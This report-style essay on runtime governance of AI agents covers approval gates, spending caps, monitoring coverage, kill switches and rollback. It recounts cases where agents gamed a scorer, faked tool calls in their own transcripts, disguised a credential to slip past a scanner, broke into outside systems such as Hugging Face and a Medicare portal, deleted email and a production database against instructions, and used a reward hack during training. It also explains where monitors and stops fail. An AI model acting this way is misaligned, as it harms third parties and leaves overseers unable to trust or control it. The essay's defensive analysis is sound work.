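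A separate check works only if the agent cannot act without going through it. Kaptein and colleagues mention an agent that bypasses the approved email tool by writing its own function for sending email. To prevent this, the organisation would have to block the agent's direct access to the mail server and keep the mail credentials in the checking service. Even then, the service cannot limit an agent that someone runs outside the platform.

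The delay is often minor. If each check takes 50 milliseconds, a run with 200 tool calls takes ten seconds longer, which few people would notice in a run of half an hour. It matters more for an agent that trades on fast-moving prices. Reliability is a bigger concern, because every agent depends on the service. If the service fails, the platform can either deny all calls, which stops every agent, or let them through without limits until the service recovers. The six agencies recommend fail-safe defaults, and for payments this means denying the call.

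SAFR allows two forms of integration, according to Fintech News Singapore. With native integration, the agent produces a governance record before each proposed action. With a gateway, separate software intercepts an existing agent's calls to other systems. The gateway is probably easier for a bank that already runs many agents or buys them from vendors, because the bank does not have to rewrite them. Native integration can give the check more information, such as which documents the agent consulted, but the bank has to trust the agent's software to declare every action accurately. A bank could use both and compare the agent's records with the calls the gateway intercepts.

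### When an authorised agent becomes unsafe

Critics object that an agent can become unsafe without losing its authority. A model update may change how it interprets complaints, or an attacker may take control of it. In either case, its identity would still be valid and its actions might all be within its limits.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe such a case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool the agent uses, gains the agent's privileges, and then changes contracts and approves payments. No alert fires, and the logs look legitimate because the attacker acted under a trusted identity. Narrower permissions would have reduced the damage, but an attacker could still have misused whatever access the agent needed for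 its work.

The shop's £2,000 daily cap limits the loss from a large fraud but can miss a small one. Suppose honest refunds come to £1,600 a day, and customers find a wording that gets the agent to refund undamaged goods. If the agent pays out as much in fraudulent refunds as in honest ones, the total reaches the cap well before closing time, with £1,000 lost. The manager will probably investigate, because honest customers will complain that their refunds have stopped. But if the fraud comes to £390 a day, the total stays below the cap, and the shop could lose more than £140,000 in a year. A lower cap would reduce that loss, but it would also turn away honest customers on busy days.

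Defenders of limits reply that an agent's authority does not have to stay fixed. The six agencies suggest lowering an agent's trust score when it behaves abnormally, and comparing its current objectives with an approved baseline before it acts. These measures could catch an agent that has changed since its approval, but they lose the main advantage of a fixed limit, which works even if nothing detects the change. A monitor that misses the fraud will not lower the agent's trust score. The shop would be safer setting fixed limits at a loss it could bear if every monitor failed, and treating automatic reductions as an extra layer.

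Agents can also evade some limits more easily than others. OpenAI's long-running model disguised a credential to get past a scanner that looked for credentials in the text of the request. It could not have done this if it had never held the credential. Where an organisation can choose, removing an agent's access is therefore more dependable than inspecting how the agent uses it.

Limits don't prevent harm that involves no forbidden action. For example, a spending cap won't stop a shop's agent from wrongly refusing refunds to customers who write in poor English, because refusing a refund doesn't increase spending. The shop could require a person to review every refusal, but that would bring back the workload that the limits were meant to remove.

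## Whether staff can see everything their agents do

Every control described so far works only on activity that reaches it. The shop's manager can refuse a refund only if the request enters her queue, and a monitor can flag a run only if someone has connected it to that run. All four views therefore depend on coverage, the share of agent activity that reaches a control.

A coverage figure can mislead because it depends on what is counted in the total. For example, OpenAI said in March 2026 that its internal monitor missed less than 0.1% of traffic, but it counted only standard deployments of coding agents. In July, other OpenAI agents attacked an outside company during a test. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the attack that its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on internal coding rather than on research workloads such as training and testing.

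Four problems can keep staff from seeing what an agent does. The agent may be unregistered, or it may act outside the platform. The record may name the wrong actor, or staff may not understand an accurate record.

### Agents nobody registered

Suppose a clerk at the shop uses her own login to connect an AI model to the support inbox, so it can answer customers while she is at lunch. The shop's register does not list this agent, its approval gate never receives the agent's requests, and its monitor never reads the agent's messages.

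*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) argues that organisations have to search for agents, because anyone who can send requests to a model can create one. Identity checks work only on agents that present themselves, policy checks only on agents that ask permission, and audit records only on agents that act through the platform. The clerk's agent does none of these things, so improving those controls would not reveal it.

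Oswal and Cadeddu suggest finding such agents by checking for mismatches between the code that creates agents, the deployments that run them and the credentials issued to them. An agent that exists only in code is no threat, but a running program with a valid credential and no known code needs urgent attention. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or key not in the register. Refusing access would stop an unknown agent with its own key, but not the clerk's agent, which logs in as her. A monthly comparison would also miss agents that exist for only one task.

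The logic is persuasive, but there is little evidence about how well discovery works in practice. Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which is piloting a control system of this kind, and they report no measured outcomes. Their system records attempted actions that it has no rule for, but only from agents that already send it their requests. They have built and tested a tool that scans code for unknown agents, but the running system doesn't use it.

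### Actions outside the platform

A registered agent can also act where the platform keeps no record. Fortune (2026) describes research into apparent AI agents on DseWiki, a German wiki. About half of their accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others. The activity stopped abruptly after visits linked to OpenAI web addresses, and the researchers inferred that OpenAI staff had noticed the agents and shut them down. This evidence is circumstantial, since anyone can put "OpenAI" in a username. But the wiki's moderators could read every post, while a platform that logged only web addresses would record an agent's visit to the site but not what it wrote there.

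If an outside service keeps its own record, staff can compare it with their own traces. The shop could match each refund on the payment service's daily statement to a trace, and any refund without a trace must have come from somewhere else. Most websites send no such statement to the people whose agents visit them. To see what agents do on those sites, an organisation has to send all outgoing traffic through a gateway it controls, and it still depends on the site's owner to report harm that the traffic does not reveal.

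### Records that name the wrong actor

In the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario, an attacker takes over one of a trusted agent's tools and acts through the agent. The log can contain every fraudulent payment without identifying the attacker. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy" because someone without authority is using its authority. Other agents in the scenario have come to trust the procurement agent's outputs. If they act on a false approval, their logs will agree with it, and an investigator could mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

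Shared logins cause a simpler version of this problem. If the clerk's lunchtime agent sends an abusive email, the shop will blame the clerk. Giving each agent a separate identity fixes that but not the procurement case, where the agent's identity was genuine. In that case, staff need to know what the agent read just before it acted and whether any of its tools had changed since the last review.

Responsibility is also hard to trace when several agents share a decision. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe planning, retrieval and execution agents that together approve a wrong payment. Each agent handles only part of the task and the logs are fragmented, so staff struggle to find the decision that caused the error.

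### What OpenAI's records held before the Hugging Face attack

Agents' logs are often long, repetitive and loosely structured, so staff can have a detailed record without knowing what is in it. This happened at OpenAI before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to attack a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended the agents to work without access to the internet or to one another. Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. Models have never solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

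The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on Hugging Face's live systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

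The two accounts differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes them as trying to steal solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. A monitor that looks only for stolen answers could therefore miss an agent studying the scorer.

OpenAI staff had seen parts of this behaviour weeks earlier:

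- **Around 26 May:** an internal team noticed an agent using a message board, and instances of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- **5 July:** after the agents' activity had brought down an internal service, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service and blocked the weaknesses they had found.
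- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's responders to files containing Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July, the two companies compared findings and realised they were probably investigating the same attack. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites unnamed people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI noticed the attack only well after the threat was over.

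### What the investigators could not establish

Wijk and colleagues worked from 1.2 million message-board entries, many of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They estimate that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. There was far too much material for people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. During six days at OpenAI's offices, they used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied. The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

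They also could not be certain that the records were genuine. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had faked a tool call, so the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. Every case they found was a small, obvious test, but skilled fakes would be harder to spot. They thought it possible but unlikely that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July.

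The investigators could not answer some questions about the attack, such as why a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July. OpenAI had limited their work to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions, which left out how the behaviour arose in training and how well the company's safeguards worked. Outsiders have therefore not tested OpenAI's account of the May sighting or of the decision on 27 June to let the test continue.

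### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's breaches

In June, another OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the agent accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the company found no evidence that it accessed patient records.

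OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it searched old records after the Hugging Face attack. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the Australian government released in November, the search covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later.

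OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the Australian government might never have found the breach itself, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models review about 50 petabytes of data, in a search that went back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

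Anthropic has also had breaches, which it disclosed on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). They happened during misconfigured tests dating back to April, so three months or more may have passed between a breach and its disclosure. At the October hearing, Anthropic said it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government websites and found none.

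The table compares the delays in 2026. Blank cells have no confirmed date.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | | |
| OpenAI agents create files on Hugging Face without permission | 26 May | | |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September |
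| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Further hack affecting the New South Wales government | Around the start of October | | Within 48 hours |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face break-in to connect it to its own agents. It took up to 55 days to find the Medicare breach and then at least 29 more to report it. Better monitoring could have helped OpenAI find the Medicare breach sooner, but the reporting delay had another cause, since the company already knew about the breach by then. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone.

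### Whether the fault lay in coverage or in the response

Some of this evidence suggests that fuller coverage would have prevented harm. In OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face attack, its newer monitoring raised an alert more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also reran Auto-review on some of the runs involved and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Both were OpenAI's own tests on a known attack, so they probably overstate how well the systems would have performed in July.

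The case from New South Wales is more convincing because it happened live. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's statement that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm for forbidden use of the internet, and that this allowed it to warn the state government within 48 hours. The warning came much faster than in the Medicare case, but OpenAI had also promised by then to report incidents sooner, so monitoring may not be the only reason. The warning also shows that OpenAI detected the hack faster, but not that it prevented it.

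Other evidence suggests that OpenAI had enough information but did not act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), a commentary from a security advisory firm, takes a similar view. The decision on 27 June is the best support for this view, because responders knew that agents were scanning the network and had built a message board, and which test the agents came from. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

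In fairness to the on-call staff, ExploitGym is a hacking test, so a network scan by an agent there is much less alarming than the same scan by a refund agent. The scan also did not show that agents would attack another company two weeks later. Responders would have learned more about what the agents intended from the messages on the board and the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning did not yet routinely cover such tests.

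The two explanations fit different periods. By 5 July, OpenAI knew that agents in one of its tests had taken administrator control of an internal service. That was reason enough to keep the test off until staff understood what the agents had been doing, and staff didn't need a new monitor to decide this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from ExploitGym runs that began after the tests resumed on 7 July, so leaving the test off would have prevented that attack. During the attack, the problem was monitoring coverage. OpenAI's report describes no alert between 5 and 19 July, so the on-call staff had nothing to act on.

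Poor coverage also explains why OpenAI took so long to find the Medicare breach. OpenAI had a record of the run, but nothing appears to have examined it until the later search. Even so, an alert might not have prevented the breach, because the agent could have finished before staff paused it. Information Age puts the break-in between about 4 and 5 am, Australian time. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing, then gives them up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before it expects them to pause the work. Preventing the breach would probably have required software that blocked the action.

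### Tests that could settle the dispute

An independent tester could measure coverage by planting harmless actions that resemble misconduct, such as a request to a forbidden but empty server. The tester would spread them across every kind of work that agents do, including training and evaluation, without warning the staff who handle alerts. For each action, the tester would check whether it was recorded, whether it raised an alert, and whether anyone responded in time. The invented results below show how the test would distinguish poor coverage from a poor response.

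| Of 100 planted actions | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Appear in the records | 40 | 98 |
| Raise an alert | 35 | 90 |
| Lead staff to act in time | 32 | 12 |

Company A's staff respond to nearly every alert but never learn about most of the planted actions, so the company should extend its monitoring. Company B's staff already see almost everything but ignore most of their alerts, and more monitoring would only add to the alerts they ignore.

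The list of workloads to test should come from computing bills or network records, because a list from the monitoring team would leave out any workload the team did not know about. To test discovery, the tester could create unregistered agents in several ways, including through an employee's login, and record how many the staff find and how quickly. To test attribution, the tester could take over an agent's tool, as the attacker does in the procurement scenario, and ask staff to work out from the records where the instruction came from.

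A blind replay could help settle what should have happened on 27 June. Experienced responders from outside OpenAI would receive the information the on-call staff had that day, with names removed and alerts from harmless tests mixed in. They would then decide which tests to stop. A second group would do the same, but would also receive the agents' messages and reasoning. If most of the first group stopped ExploitGym, the staff on duty already had enough information to act. If only the second group stopped it, fuller monitoring would have made the difference. Some responders might recognise the attack because it is now so well known, so the replay would work better with incidents that OpenAI has not publicised.

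Such work requires access that companies rarely give outsiders. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations to examine whether misbehaviour arose from particular training runs and whether the developer's fixes address the cause, and it expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Testing with planted actions takes much less time, and a company could have the tests repeated every month. Repetition is worthwhile because controls can fail unnoticed. One of Oswal and Cadeddu's own components, which was supposed to verify audit records, verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. A planted record with a deliberate fault would have exposed the failure on the first day.

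## Whether staff can stop an agent in time and undo its actions

An alert is useful only if the person who reads it can stop the agent. In two cases from 2026, staff had no effective way to do so. One agent kept deleting a Meta researcher's email while she used her phone to order it to stop, and another deleted a company's database in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to react.

### From a new instruction to a fleet-wide stop

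The mildest intervention is to redirect the agent with a new instruction, such as "check the photograph before you refund anything". Staff can also pause it, which keeps the run's state so that work can continue later. They can require approval for actions it used to take alone, or remove one of its tools. Revoking its credentials cancels the keys and logins it uses to reach other systems. Isolating the agent cuts its connections but leaves it running, so investigators can watch it. Terminating it ends the program. The strongest intervention is to stop a whole fleet, meaning every agent an organisation runs or every agent of one type.

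Each of these can leave something running. The refund agent might have a queue of approved refunds, a payments sub-agent, a nightly job that retries failed payments, and a login token for the payment service. The table shows what typically happens to each, but platforms differ, so staff should test their own.

| Intervention | Queued actions | Sub-agents | Scheduled jobs | Credentials already issued |
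|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect | Run unless the agent cancels them | Follow old instructions unless the agent passes on the new one | Start as planned | Still work |
| Pause | Wait if the platform holds the queue | Continue unless the pause covers them | Start unless the pause covers the schedule | Still work |
| Require approval | Wait if they have yet to pass the gate | Wait only if the gate covers their calls | Start, then wait at the gate | Still work outside the gate |
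| Remove a tool | Fail if they need the tool | Keep the tool if they have their own access | Start, then fail at that step | Still work by other routes |
| Revoke credentials | Fail if the connected system checks again | Continue if they have their own | Fail unless they have their own | Stop working, sometimes only at expiry |
| Isolate | Run if another system already holds them | Continue if they run elsewhere | Start if they run elsewhere | Still work for anyone with a copy |
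| Terminate | Run if a separate service holds them | May continue as separate programs | Start a new run | Work until they expire |
| Stop the fleet | Run if a connected system holds them | Stop if the platform knows about them | Stop if the order covers the schedule | Still work unless staff revoke them |

Terminating an agent may therefore not be enough to stop it. The nightly job will start a new copy with the same instructions, and the old token may still give access to the payment service. Revoking the token can also be slow to take effect, because some services check its signature and expiry time but not whether it has been revoked. A token issued for an hour may then work for the rest of that hour.

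A manager who suspects fraud needs to combine several of these interventions: pause the agent and its sub-agent, hold the queue, switch off the nightly job and revoke the token. She should then check the payment service's own records to confirm that the refunds have stopped, because a "stopped" label on the agent platform applies only to the agent.

Sub-agents are the easiest to miss when stopping an agent, because some agents create them without human involvement. In the design that Luo and Leon-Garcia propose, one component, the orchestrator, controls which agents, tools and permissions an application has at any moment. A stop command sent through the orchestrator could reach every sub-agent it tracks.

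Closing a chat window may not stop an agent, because the agent often runs on a server or another computer. Some agents run inside the program that the user closes and may stop with it. Users need to know which kind they have before something goes wrong.

### The OpenClaw agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026, an agent on the open-source platform OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails from the main inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), the agent had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox before Yue connected it to her main one.

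Yue believes the size of the real inbox triggered compaction, according to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*. Compaction shortens the earlier part of a long agent session to make room for new text. If the shortened version left out her instruction to wait, the model would no longer have had it.

Yue tried to stop the agent from her phone, failed, and ran to the Mac mini, the small desktop computer that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host". PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* (2026) describes her screenshots, in which she wrote "do not do that" and then several variations on a stop command, but never the word "stop" alone. Another user replied that "stop" by itself makes OpenClaw abort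 its current task, and that anyone with several tasks queued has to repeat it.

Krebs on Security (2026) gives the same account of the failed messages, but all these reports rely on Yue's own posts and screenshots. PC Gamer says the incident may never have happened. Yue's account is more credible because it is unflattering: she works on AI safety and called what she did a "rookie mistake".

If the reply about the bare "stop" is correct, OpenClaw had a remote stop, but a specialist could not find it in a panic. A stop control should act directly on the software running the agent rather than depend on the exact wording of a message. It should also work from a phone and report which tasks it has ended. The agent apologised to Yue and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but that promise was only text in the session, and a later compaction could remove it too.

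### The timing condition

A stop prevents a harm only if it meets this condition:

*time to detect + time to decide + time to propagate < time until the harm*

Propagation is the time a stop command takes to reach every program, queue and credential involved. If the payment service checks for cancelled tokens only once an hour, an agent may keep making payments for up to an hour after its token is cancelled, however quickly staff decided to stop it.

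Suppose a company's agent merges duplicate customer records, taking one action every two seconds, and it starts merging records that belong to different people. A monitor raises an alert after 10 minutes, an engineer spends 15 minutes reading the trace and deciding what to do, and the stop takes another 5 minutes to reach every part of the system. In those 30 minutes, the agent takes 900 actions.

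The company can reduce that number by shortening any of the three delays. Pausing the agent after one minute and investigating afterwards would shorten the engineer's whole response to 16 minutes. The company could also slow the agent down, or have the platform pause it automatically after a set number of merges.

| Control | Wrong merges before the agent stops |
|---|---|
| Person stops the agent after 30 minutes | 900 |
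| Person pauses first and investigates later, 16 minutes in all | 480 |
| Platform allows one merge every 30 seconds, person stops the agent after 30 minutes | 60 |
| Platform pauses the agent after 100 merges in an hour | 100 |

The automatic pause takes effect after 3 minutes and 20 seconds, before the monitor has raised its alert. It works without detecting whether the merges are wrong, so it also halts the agent on a day when 150 sets of records really do need merging. A spending cap, such as the shop's £2,000 daily limit on refunds, works the same way. A person can tell good merges from bad ones, but the agent can make more merges while they check. Automatic limits and human review work well together because the limits restrict the damage while the person decides.

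Some AI labs' procedures are slow compared with how quickly an agent can act. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets targets of up to 30 minutes to issue an alert after monitoring surfaces concerning activity, and up to 30 more minutes for staff to rule out a false alarm. An agent acting every two seconds could take 1,800 actions in that hour.

Anthropic has a faster procedure for its cyber evaluations, which test how well models can attack computer systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags either, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The person's response time then matters much less, although the classifier still has to recognise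 the behaviour.

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea for agents that control robots. They put monitoring, interruption, rollback and human override in a layer outside the agent and ran 1,000 randomised trials in simulation. When conditions changed during a task, unsafe execution continued in 22.2% of cases with the layer and in 100% without it. The rival systems checked actions before they began and detected none of the violations that arose later, while the new layer detected 61.3%. Recovery succeeded in 90.7% of cases. Real robots may do worse than the researchers' own simulation, but the results show why checking an action beforehand cannot replace being able to interrupt it.

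### A production database deleted in nine seconds

At PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental companies, a coding agent deleted the live database too quickly for anyone to stop it. The agent, running in the programming tool Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this with one command. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the incident to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's customers use the software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, and some cannot operate without it, writes the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

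Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, published its own explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab writes there that the agent was working on an unrelated problem and judged that deleting the storage volume was a reasonable step. It found a long-lived token on the user's computer that gave access to everything in the account, and used it to send the delete command straight to Railway's programming interface. Someone who deleted the volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but the programming interface ran the deletion at once.

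Crane wrote that the command had deleted all the volume's backups, but Abdelwahab said that the deletion made them look unavailable on screen and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere, regardless of what the customer has set up. Railway recovered the data, so at least one usable copy had survived. However, PocketOS could not see that copy during the outage, and backups do little to shorten an outage if staff cannot find them.

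Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the programming interface and delayed the deletion of backups too. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* interprets Railway's post as accepting some of the blame. The delay extends the time before a deletion causes harm from nine seconds to two days, which is long enough for a person to notice and undo it.

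Abdelwahab's claim that the same problem cannot happen again is too strong. If an agent deletes a rarely used database on a Friday evening, the 48 hours will run out on Sunday, before anyone returns to work. A token with access to the whole account could also let an agent do damage that a delayed deletion does not cover. Railway recommends connecting agents through a newer service that issues short-lived tokens for chosen projects, which would address more of the risk.

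### Three ways to undo an agent's actions

Rollback means returning systems to their state before an agent acted. The simplest method is to restore a snapshot, a saved copy of the data at one moment. Suppose the company with the faulty merging agent takes a snapshot at 2 am each day. Restoring the whole database after stopping the agent at 2.30 pm would undo the 900 wrong merges but also erase twelve and a half hours of valid orders. Hourly snapshots would reduce that loss to about half an hour. Staff could also restore the snapshot as a separate copy and use the agent's trace to repair only the affected records, which keeps the new orders but takes longer.

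A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. For example, to merge two customer records, an agent copies the orders from one record to the other and then deletes the first. If the agent is stopped between these steps without a transaction, the customer has duplicate orders. With a transaction, the database discards the unfinished merge. Railway's staged changes work similarly for a project's settings and services. Users can review a batch of changes, and nothing takes effect until they deploy it. A transaction usually can't extend across several companies' systems, so a shop's database can discard an unfinished order update but can't reverse a refund that a payment service has already made.

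In those cases, staff need a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the old one. The shop might charge a customer's card to recover a wrongful refund. The original payment stays in the records, and the new charge can fail if the card has expired or the customer disputes it. Staff should also decide the order of these actions. If the shop emails customers about mistaken refunds before checking the list, it may have to apologise to honest customers twice.

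Restored data and real-world effects need separate treatment:

| Agent's action | What staff can restore or offset | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes customer records | The records, from a snapshot | Time lost and decisions made without them |
| Pays a wrongful refund | The money, if the customer or bank returns it | Fees, disputes and any money already spent |
| Sends a false email | A correction | The recipient has read the first message and may have acted on it |
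| Discloses a password | Security, by changing the password | Anything an intruder did before the change |
| Discloses medical details | Nothing, although staff can ask the recipient to delete them | The recipient's knowledge |

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rollback requires clearly defined "safe states" for a system to return to, and that returning to one may be impossible after an agent takes irreversible actions. They are right about the medical details. For data, the safe state is often hard to choose because the latest snapshot may already contain the fault. Staff need the trace to work out when the agent first went wrong.

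In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back the training of its model Mythos Preview after staff noticed it writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward intended for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version saved before the model had learned these habits, and changed the training tasks before continuing. This restored the model, but it would not have reversed anything the model had done outside its training environment.

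### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026, both companies also paused whole categories of their models' work after unauthorised actions, including the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI first barred its most advanced models from any research-cluster run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could resume.

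OpenAI later announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its newest models intended for release. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI held back its largest run for longer, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI paused training again in September, after a model in training reached the internet. That pause ended on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

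| Pause | Scope and exceptions | Duration | Condition for restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Research runs by its most advanced models that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Varied by workload | Review of each workload, with changes to some |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on newest models intended for release; smaller runs continued | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and new safety requirements |
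| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | Until 1 October | Internet access blocked and containment tested by teams of agents |
| Anthropic, August | External cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly internal ones | External tests resumed by 31 August | Blocking classifier, stronger sandboxes and new rules for outside testers |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks; some remained paused on 31 August | Classifier in place, with manual review for some environments |

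These pauses could only prevent further incidents, because the break-in at Hugging Face had ended a week before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The pauses were also selective, which made them easier to sustain. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its new environments first, whereas a laboratory that could only stop everything would have had to halt the safety research it needed for the restart.

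The companies set their own restart conditions and largely judged for themselves whether they had met them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments and large-scale attempts by its own models to break out of them. This was a demanding test, as it found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. Outside checks were more limited. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that an earlier pilot review had found an exploit that could have let hundreds of agent actions go unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

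OpenAI reported that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Its expanded monitoring continues after the restart, and OpenAI estimates that this uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

### Whether a kill switch needs to know its trigger

A kill switch shuts down a system when a specified event occurs. Gardhouse and colleagues object that someone has to anticipate that event, which will often be impossible for an agent working in new situations. For example, a shop could write a rule that stops its agent after a second refund on one order, but that rule wouldn't stop the agent from emailing customers' addresses to a stranger.

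The objection is strong against switches triggered by a particular kind of misconduct, but weaker against limits on quantity. The cap of 100 merges an hour, for example, applies whatever has gone wrong. But someone still has to choose the number in advance, and any cap above zero can let through a single harmful action.

Staff can stop an agent manually when it does something that no trigger was written to catch. This helps when harm builds up slowly, but it would not have saved PocketOS's database. Models have resisted shutdown in some experiments, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down. A stop should therefore never depend on an agent's cooperation.

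Safe defaults cover some of the remaining cases. The six agencies recommend configuring agents to stop and refer the matter to a person when they are uncertain. But an agent may be confidently wrong, so the platform should also apply defaults that do not rely on the agent's judgement. For example, it could issue credentials that last ten minutes and renew them only while the monitor is working and someone is on call. If the monitor crashed, the agent would lose access within ten minutes, even if nobody had predicted the crash. The agencies also suggest rate limits that interrupt long-running tasks.

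An organisation can also abandon a threshold it has set for stopping. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back a commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. A written threshold for a fleet-wide stop therefore works only if the organisation is willing to keep it, while a cap built into a payment tool applies until someone changes the software.

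### The cost of a mistaken stop

Stopping agents can also do harm. Railway went offline in May 2026, and Backlist's *Railway outage postmortem* (2026) quotes a Railway post attributing the outage to Google's suspension of several accounts, including Railway's. Railway had spread its systems across several Google data centres, but this did not help because the suspension applied to the account. Whatever Google's reason, suspending the whole account affected every customer who depended on Railway.

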